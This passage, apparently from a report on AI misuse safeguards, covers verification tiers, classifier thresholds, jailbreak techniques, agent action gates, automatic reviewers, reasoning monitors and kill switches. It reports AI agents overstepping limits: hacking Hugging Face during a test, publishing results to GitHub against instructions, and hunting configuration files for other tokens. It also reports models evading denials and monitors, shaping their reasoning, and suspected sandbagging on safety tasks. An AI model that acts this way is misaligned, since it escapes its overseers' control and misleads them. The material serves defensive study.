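A provider can also apply looser filters to people whose work it has checked. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone developing a weapon could ask many of the same questions. Knowing who is asking may help with this problem, which a better text classifier cannot fully solve.

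Anthropic already exempted some users from its classifiers in May 2025, after manually checking their organisations, compliance with its policies and information security. The scheme for security work now has three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
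| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain data, except organisations with an exemption. Members may still see mistaken blocks on work their tier allows.

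Biologists have waited longer for access. In August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government. Researchers can now apply to use a newer model's advanced biology abilities, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a similar scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber. Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, describes it as part of an industry-wide fight over who gets the most capable systems.

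The main objection is that such schemes make AI companies gatekeepers for whole professions. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Small testing firms without an industry accreditation or similar proof need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to US organisations. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

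In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic replies that it aims to give this level of capability to as many defenders as it safely can. It also argues that an authorised attack differs from a criminal one only in who carries it out and with whose permission. The two-day target and the tier for individuals make access less restrictive, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

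This is a good reason to check identities, but not to let the company selling the model make the final decision. An outside body could hear appeals, and published rejection rates would show whether small firms and foreign applicants are rejected more often.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose the operator knows the probability p that an exchange is harmful. It should block the exchange if the expected cost of letting it through is higher than the expected cost of blocking it:

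p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

C_miss is the loss from missing a harmful exchange, and C_false is the loss from blocking a harmless one. If C_miss is 10,000 times C_false, the operator should block any exchange with more than about a 0.01% probability of being harmful.

A classifier's score is usually not this probability. Suppose half of its training examples were harmful, but only one real exchange in 100,000 is. A score of 88% means odds of about 7.3 to 1 in the training data. In real traffic, the same score means odds of about 7.3 to 100,000, or a probability of 0.007%. The table applies this correction to the threshold.

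| One miss costs as much as | Block if the real probability exceeds | Threshold on the classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10,000 false alarms | 0.01% | 91% |
| 100,000 false alarms | 0.001% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 false alarms | 0.0001% | 9% |

The correction works only if the training examples resemble real exchanges, so an operator should check the result on labelled traffic. Before changing the threshold, the operator should compare the change in misses with the change in false alarms, not the totals. The filter described at the start of this section blocks 52 harmless exchanges for each attack it stops. If a lower threshold caught three of the five missed attacks but blocked 30,000 more harmless exchanges, it would block 10,000 more harmless exchanges for each additional attack it stopped.

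Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them makes false alarms less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold. Verifying users reduces the share of attackers among them, which justifies a higher threshold. A higher threshold is also easier to justify if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, because a missed attack then does less harm.

By this last measure, one of Anthropic's changes looks hard to justify. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, but it still trained a classifier to block the researchers' technique. The classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases and flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The direct security benefit was probably small, though the US government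 had restricted access to Fable 5 because of the Amazon finding and worked with Anthropic on the new classifier.

If it costs the kettle shop €2 to have an employee check a refund, holding a €40 refund is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 5%. For a €400 refund the figure is 0.5%, so the shop should lower its threshold as the amount rises.

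## Routes around the filters

A filter's threshold affects only the traffic that the filter receives and can interpret. Attackers can disguise a request, split it across several accounts, or run a copy of the model that has no filter. Some of a provider's own work also bypasses the filters.

### Content the filter cannot interpret

A filter misses harmful text when the protected model can interpret the text but the filter can't. Cunningham and colleagues divide the attacks that got past the older pair of classifiers into two types. Reconstruction attacks scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material, and output obfuscation attacks disguise the answer.

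The exchange classifier, which reads the answer next to its prompt, was meant to counter both. Once the model starts to answer, the reassembled pieces often look like a cipher, which the classifier has learned to block. But some disguises may defeat the classifier even when it can read the whole conversation. The attacker and the model may share a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't follow. A more capable model can be easier to attack for this reason, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. A provider that upgrades its model should therefore test the old filter again.

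An activation probe avoids part of this problem, but Google's probe for Gemini still missed many attacks rewritten as stories.

### Harm spread over several requests or accounts

An attacker can also keep each message harmless on its own. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft found a series of innocent-looking questions could steer a model to forbidden content in fewer than ten exchanges. A filter that rereads the whole conversation can detect the drift, but not if the attacker continues in a new conversation or under another name.

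OpenAI therefore runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. For Astra, it also widened the context that its monitors read for high-risk users (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). An account gets this closer reading only after it attracts suspicion, so someone who keeps opening new accounts can avoid it for a while. Providers can link such accounts through their logs, but they can't see what the same person asks on a rival's service.

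Stolen accounts are another risk, because a thief would get any looser filters the owner had been granted. OpenAI requires individuals in its access programme for security work to turn on stronger account protection to keep using its most capable models for cybersecurity.

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task. It argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that finding a new jailbreak for each turn would take a great deal of effort. If an attacker had a 90% chance of getting each of 50 steps past the filter, they would get all 50 through on the first try only 0.5% of the time. But a block barely hinders an attacker who can retry the step, so the argument depends on blocks having consequences, such as closer monitoring or a ban. It also doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, which works at every step.

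### Traffic that never passes the filter

Developers often test models without the production filters, because a blocked answer would hide what the model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented this. If so, the company already had adequate filters but hadn't applied them to the test traffic.

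AISI had a milder problem of the same kind. During an evaluation that began on 25 July, models from two companies went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in all internal work that involves tools, and the monitor alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that didn't yet meet the new rules. Tests of dangerous abilities still can't have a filter that blocks answers, but they can run one that only records its verdicts. Someone then has to respond to the alarms, and the test environment has to contain the model until they do. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors on sabotage tasks when instructed to.

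Training the model to stay within its limits also helps, but the evidence on Astra is mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and added decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Later in September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Good behaviour in one test is therefore a poor reason to leave internal traffic unmonitored.

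### Model weights outside the provider's service

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's filters. According to AISI, basic techniques can also remove its trained refusals cheaply. The developer can publish a corrected version, but this doesn't change the copies people already have. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model can also weaken its refusals, but the provider still controls the service.

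Protection for an open model has to be in the weights. Representation rerouting is one option, although someone with the weights can undo it. Another is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI describes early evidence that this can block harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but it is still unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice. A user can also give the model the missing information in a document.

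Closed models face the same problem if someone steals the weights, which is one reason OpenAI encrypts Astra's. But even if the weights stayed secret, open models would later reach the same abilities. The *Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, using outside data. If that gap holds for dangerous abilities, filters on the leading hosted models delay wide access to a new ability by perhaps half a year. AISI considers such a delay useful because it gives defenders time to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

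### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising text to get it past a filter can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice exam in biology, chemistry and physics. They used two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

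Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack cut the model's lead over guessing from 49 points to about seven, and the second cut it by about half. An attacker who needed the model to solve new scientific problems would get little from the first attack. Someone who only wanted it to repeat a known procedure might lose less, since that takes less reasoning than the exam.

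Cunningham and colleagues caution that attackers can find attacks that preserve more of the model's ability, as the difference between these two suggests. Later cybersecurity results support them. OpenAI used an automated search to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, then tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with blocking switched off. Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreaks that AISI found for the same model also seemed to leave its abilities intact. Providers therefore can't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

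### Three ways to measure robustness

The simplest measure is the share of attacks in a fixed set that succeed. The test is easy to repeat, so developers can use it to compare versions of a system. But the attacks don't adapt to the defence, and their origin affects the result. OpenAI generated the fixed set in Astra's system card with programs instructed to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. To make the test a fairer guide to future attacks, half of the prompts came from an attacker program that had not been used in Astra's training. AISI warned in November 2026 that the choice of attacks can also make evaluations of monitors misleading.

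OpenAI also uses attackers that change their approach after each answer. The model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would withstand all 100 attempts only 37% of the time, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

Another measure, which Anthropic used to compare its classifiers, is the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand attempts. It takes account of human ingenuity, but counts careless and brilliant attempts equally. If testers sent twice as many useless prompts, the system would appear twice as robust. Systems with similar rates can also differ in how long testers need to find a weakness. Anthropic's two-stage cascade had almost the same rate as the earlier exchange classifier, but testers found a serious weakness in the cascade sooner, after 33 hours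 on average.

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is closer to the effort a real attacker would need, but it depends heavily on the experts' skill, access and knowledge from earlier tests, and a single search may succeed by luck. The measure covers only discovery, and a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take minutes to copy if someone publishes it. A compliant answer can also be wrong, so none of these is a direct measure of the harm an attacker could do.

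### How the figures have moved

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its best evidence that safeguards are improving comes from comparing two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts used a publicly known weakness to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Getting past the second model's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new attack.

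Protection outside biology was much weaker. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team says that getting past the same model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI also found that models' capability, measured by GPQA scores, explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

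In 2026, AISI's published results on OpenAI's models mostly concerned cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. The red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's then-newest chatbot, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. In July, AISI, which had special access, again often needed only hours to get past the safeguards on GPT-5.6. These times show that experts could still break a leading company's cyber safeguards within a working day, though they can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology.

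The research organisation FAR.AI got a very different result for the same model in the same month. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The table is based on FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

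| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI tested known techniques, while AISI's experts could develop new ones and watch how the safeguards reacted. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards can therefore work well against someone who copies attacks from the internet and still fail within hours against a specialist. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. Its results also show that one company's filters achieve little on their own if an attacker can get the same help from another model for $58.

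OpenAI reports a large improvement in Astra's refusals. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biology requests, the share of unsafe responses rose from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 5.7% for Sol, then fell to 0.2% for Astra. The biology figures cover only the model's responses, so they don't measure whether the filters around it improved.

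### Repair after a discovery

A provider has to learn of a weakness before fixing it. Bug bounties are one way to find weaknesses, and Anthropic's programme for its first classifiers turned up one universal jailbreak. OpenAI also ran an automated search, which used the equivalent of 80 years of computing on one A100 chip. Its staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, change the safeguards and try the attack again. They keep old attacks as regression tests to check that later versions still block them.

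Four private testing organisations received access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it had dealt with all their findings before launch, and it published the system card on 9 July. With the safeguards on, the universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search let the model complete 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks. After repairs, the model completed none with the same jailbreak.

That 0% applies to only one attack. AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to reveal jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had just fixed. Fixes can also cause false alarms, as they did when Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique that had led to Fable 5's suspension. Banning an account is quicker than retraining, but it stops only that user, who may already have shared the method.

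Developers who receive many jailbreak reports have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, has proposed a common rating for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from zero to three: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Capability gain matters most, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if existing tools would serve the attacker just as well, and three if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards.

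The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. The scale compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak could score three today and zero in two years, once unprotected models have caught up.

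## Checking an agent's actions before they run

An agent's request can do damage through the action it triggers, even if it contains no forbidden content. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a better way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it also published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, in text that no classifier would have flagged.

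A series of steps can also do harm that no single step does. If the kettle shop compares each refund only with the purchase price, three refunds of €15 on a €40 order all pass, and the customer gets back €5 more than she paid. A rule that adds up earlier refunds would catch this, but someone has to foresee the problem to write the rule. In one session at OpenAI, each step looked acceptable on its own, but together the steps got round a security control.

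### One refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose the shop's agent proposes to refund €40 for the kettle with the cracked lid. The shop's gate, the code between the model and the payment system, applies these rules before any money moves:

```
on refund(customer, order, amount):
    if the order record is unavailable:               HOLD
    if the order is not this customer's:              DENY
    if amount + earlier refunds > purchase price:     DENY
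    if delivery was more than 30 days ago:            DENY
    if the second model objects:                      DENY, give reason
    if amount > €100 and no employee has approved:    HOLD
    otherwise:                                        PAY, then record
```

The gate takes the price and delivery date from the order database, so it doesn't matter if the agent has misread them. The kettle arrived twelve days ago and the customer has had no earlier refund, so the request passes the fixed rules.

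A second model then checks whether the refund fits the conversation. The customer asked for her money back, so it does. If she had asked only for a new lid, the fixed rules would still allow the refund, but the second model should reject it. The agent would receive the reason and could offer her a lid instead.

A €40 refund doesn't need an employee's approval. For a €150 refund, the gate would wait and show an employee the order, the amount and the customer's message. The approval should cover only that request, so the agent can't change the amount afterwards. The limit is €100 because each check costs €2. If 2% of the refunds that get this far are wrong and the employee would catch every mistake, the check pays for itself from €100 upwards (0.02 × €100 = €2).

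The gate then makes the payment, records the request, the verdicts and the result, and sends the agent a confirmation. If the payment system doesn't respond, the gate has to check whether the payment went through before retrying, or the customer may get her money twice.

### Rules, reviewers and gateways

The shop's gate combines fixed rules with a model reviewer. It could also act as a gateway, a server that all the agent's tool calls must pass through, and hold the payment credential itself.

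| Check | What it can enforce | Added delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Exact limits on amounts, dates, tools and destinations | Hardly any, apart from looking up records | Nobody foresaw the harm, or a rule allows too much |
| Model reviewer | Whether an action fits what the user asked for | At least one more model call | It misjudges what the user agreed to, or an attacker misleads it |
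| Gateway with the credentials | That nobody can use those credentials except through the gateway | One more step on the network, plus its own checks | The agent finds other credentials, or an outage stops all agents |

A gateway can enforce the other two kinds of check. An agent that writes and runs its own code might never call the shop's refund function, but it still can't pay anyone without the credential. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* quotes Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, who recommends gateways that detect sudden spikes in calls, unusually large data transfers and repeated denials. He also advises giving each agent its own identity, permissions limited to its task, and credentials that expire.

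The weak point is any credential the gateway doesn't control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The shop would therefore have to keep payment credentials out of every file the agent can read.

### Which actions should wait for a person

An employee's time is best spent on actions that the shop cannot undo.

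| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's order record | It changes nothing | Run at once |
| Draft a reply or reserve a replacement lid | Yes | Run at once and record |
| Refund up to €100 | Only if the customer returns the money | Fixed rules and a second model |
| Refund more than €100 | The same, with more at stake | Wait for an employee as well |
| Delete order records or send customer data to outsiders | No | Deny; an employee can do it by hand if necessary |

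The shop can also make an action easier to undo by delaying it. If refunds go out at six every evening, an employee who notices a mistaken refund at noon can still cancel it.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests telling the model to finish all the work it is already allowed to do before asking for approval, so that the person can judge a concrete result. For example, "Pay €150 to this card for this order?" is easier to answer than "May I deal with this complaint?"

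A developer can instruct the model to ask before important actions, but this is less reliable than a gate. OpenAI tested such a confirmation policy on office tasks designed to provoke mistakes. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%).

### Approval fatigue

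People who have to approve many actions stop reading them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for safe commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

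Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

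The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. These facts don't explain the decline within sessions as easily. If the shop's employees caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds, checking a refund would save more than it cost only for refunds above about €735, instead of €100.

Tired users also switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

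### Two automatic reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer a second model that answers most permission requests in the user's place.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, works in its coding tool Codex. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The agent can act freely inside the sandbox but needs permission for anything outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the agent would have interrupted the user 720 times.

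The reviewer is a separate model call because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which pushes it to treat permission requests as obstacles. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. This limit is useful because some models try to get round a denial. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

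Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, which has no sandbox boundary to determine what needs review, lets the agent read files and search without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because users can review them in the version history. A classifier checks most other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and the second reasons about the actions the first flagged.

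Anthropic shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval. It also removes tool results, where outsiders could have planted instructions, and a separate probe scans those results for such instructions. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier checks the assignment first, because the second agent would treat it as a request from the user.

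Because this protection withholds tool results from the classifier, the classifier can't detect whether the agent looked up an order number or invented it. At the kettle shop, the fixed rules would make up for this by checking the order database directly.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan unless the user chooses another mode. Claude Code starts with manual approval instead if a project's settings file is set to skip all permission requests, or if the user has selected auto mode but it isn't available.

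### How often the reviewers are wrong

The companies tested their reviewers on different actions, so the table can't show which product is better.

| System | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that go beyond the user's request | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review | Synthetic attacks with planted instructions | 0.7% | – |
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |
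| Auto mode, first published results | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | – |
| Auto mode, first published results | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode, first published results | 10,000 real tool calls | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from the approval experiment | 11% | – |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% | – |

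The 0.9% for Auto-review probably overstates its false alarm rate, because users approve almost everything and the reviewer may have been right to deny some of what they approved. The 0.7% miss rate covers only three kinds of attack. It was 9.8% with deletion and tampering included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too minor to block.

Auto mode's 17% miss rate is the most realistic of the miss rates because it comes from real sessions, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of these actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but let through more than twice as many harmful actions.

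At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 tool calls would have a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block if the errors were independent. Auto mode limits the disruption by returning the reason for each block to the agent and letting the agent try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode prompts the user.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might take "clean up" as permission to overwrite earlier versions of the code. OpenAI's suggested instructions for GPT-6 leave a similar judgement to the agent, because it is not supposed to ask about anything the task strongly implies.

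More information about an action's consequences can help a classifier judge it. After Anthropic gave its classifier facts such as whether a code repository is public, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% somewhat understates the miss rate on new attacks, because Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of the attacks. But the classifier also caught about half of its earlier misses in a set that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets to outsiders.

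*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, found far more misses than Anthropic had reported. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous, so this isn't the miss rate in ordinary work. But many of the risky actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, so improving the classifier would not fix the problem. Letting these edits skip the classifier is a design flaw, because an edit inside a project can have effects elsewhere if other software acts on the file.

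Anthropic also paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks with planted instructions ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode, so the test barely measures what auto mode adds. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against Sol, so Auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

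Neither company says how many seconds its reviewer adds. The customer asking for a refund would hardly notice an extra second, but a second per review might add several minutes to a coding task that needs hundreds of reviews.

### Monitors that read the whole trajectory

Auto-review judges an action when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, so it can miss a plan that unfolds over many permitted steps. After the incidents described at the start of this section, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the agent's trajectory as it grows for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

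To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small number of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the agent had permission to end on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI does not give the monitor's miss rate or false alarm rate, but says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

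OpenAI had already been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for misaligned behaviour, actions that go against what the user or developer wants. Its monitor rates behaviour from 0 to 4, with 3 for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had it redo the last step of 54,218 past tasks in a simulation. The monitor flagged 34 of them at level 3 or higher (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). It also flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks at level 1 or 2, so pausing at every flag would interrupt about one task in seven. These rates don't measure how often the monitor is wrong. At level 4, every flag outside synthetic tests has so far been a false alarm.

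Customers' agents now have a similar monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that it would cover all of Astra's external work with tools, which would take significant computing power. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold up each action. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may already have finished when the monitor raises an alarm, and that stopping a conversation doesn't undo the action. The documentation gives no error rates.

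Coverage also depends on how the customer connects to the model. With some settings, OpenAI can stop the conversation automatically, but with others it can only send an alert. An older interface, Chat Completions, has no such monitoring. The kettle shop therefore still needs its own check before a refund is issued, because an alert may arrive too late to stop it.

### Reading the model's reasoning

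Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. Monitoring this text may show why an agent did something. If an agent does badly on a safety test, its actions alone can't show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. At the shop, the reasoning could show whether the agent misread an order or knew that the customer had not asked for a refund.

OpenAI compared monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. It scored them by multiplying the share of positive cases they caught by the share of negative cases they cleared. A monitor that catches 90% of positive cases and clears 80% of negative ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than those given only the actions, and they generally improved as the reasoning got longer.

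Astra's reasoning is less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is often shorter and sometimes empty, so the monitor has less evidence. The gap narrows when the two models write equally long reasoning, but doesn't close in every test. Monitors that see both reasoning and actions also generally do worse on Astra, while those that see only actions do better, partly because Astra's final answers disclose more about the hints it has used.

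Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much more easily than Sol or GPT-5.5 can. OpenAI told the models to follow rules while they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning at will could leave out the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI thinks the risk that Astra evades its monitors may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

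OpenAI doesn't yet know the cause, but is fairly sure that it isn't Astra's new architecture, which uses looped Transformers. These pass text through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work without producing any text. Outside experts worry more that other companies will take this technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

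OpenAI regards the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. But monitoring also helps establish whether the model behaves well. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being very worried that Astra deliberately does poor work on safety tasks it dislikes. This is his suspicion, not a test result, but such behaviour is the hardest to detect from actions alone.

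A wrong refund is visible in the request, so the shop's gate works equally well whatever Astra writes in its reasoning. Auto-review and auto mode also work equally well whatever the hidden reasoning contains, because they never read it. For harm that looks like an honest mistake, OpenAI is investigating monitors that read the model's activations instead.

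## What an emergency stop has to do

Filters and gates miss some harmful actions, and some monitors flag an action only after it has finished. People then have to stop whatever the agent is still doing. No single switch can do this, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. It takes several steps, because an agent's program, its model and the services it uses often run on different companies' machines.

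### Levels at which a stop can act

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort kill switches by level, owner and action. The level is the part of the system where the switch works, from the hardware up to the software that lets an agent take actions. The switch's owner is whoever has technical control at that level, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The action can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

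The table applies this scheme to the kettle shop, whose refund agent uses a hosted model.

| Level | Who controls it | What it halts | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The shop or the provider | One call to the model | Almost nothing |
| Session | The shop or the provider | One customer's conversation | Harmless work in the same conversation |
| Agent | The shop | Every conversation and refund the agent handles | Service to all customers with complaints |
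| Account | The provider | Everything the shop runs on the provider's models | The shop's other agents, such as one that translates product pages |
| Model version | The provider | All use of that version on the provider's service | Every other customer's work with it, unless they can switch to an older version |
| Network | The shop, its cloud company or a network operator | Traffic to or from chosen addresses | Other services at the same addresses |
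| Chip | The data centre's operator | Whatever the chip is computing | Requests from unrelated customers |
| Data centre | Its operator | Everything in the building | Services that have nothing to do with AI |

Disconnecting a chip is a poor way to stop a hosted agent. Large models run across many chips, and each chip handles requests from many customers. Disconnecting one would interrupt other customers' conversations, and the provider's software would probably move the agent to other chips. A chip-level stop makes more sense against someone running a dangerous model on machines rented for their own use.

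CSET points out that the least disruptive switch that will work depends on the incident. Blocking an address or closing an account may stop someone who is misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may require several broad actions by different owners, who then have to coordinate. But looking for the narrowest switch takes time. If the operator doesn't know where the harm comes from, it should stop a wide range of activity first and restore the harmless parts later. AISI did something similar in July. It stopped all related evaluations after finding that an agent in one test run had proposed malicious code to a public software project.

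The narrow levels are available only if someone has set them up in advance. If the refund agent and the translation agent share a credential, the shop can't revoke one agent's access without revoking the other's. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should list all their agents and divide them into small groups. None of these measures can stop copies of a model that other people run elsewhere.

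### A stop, step by step

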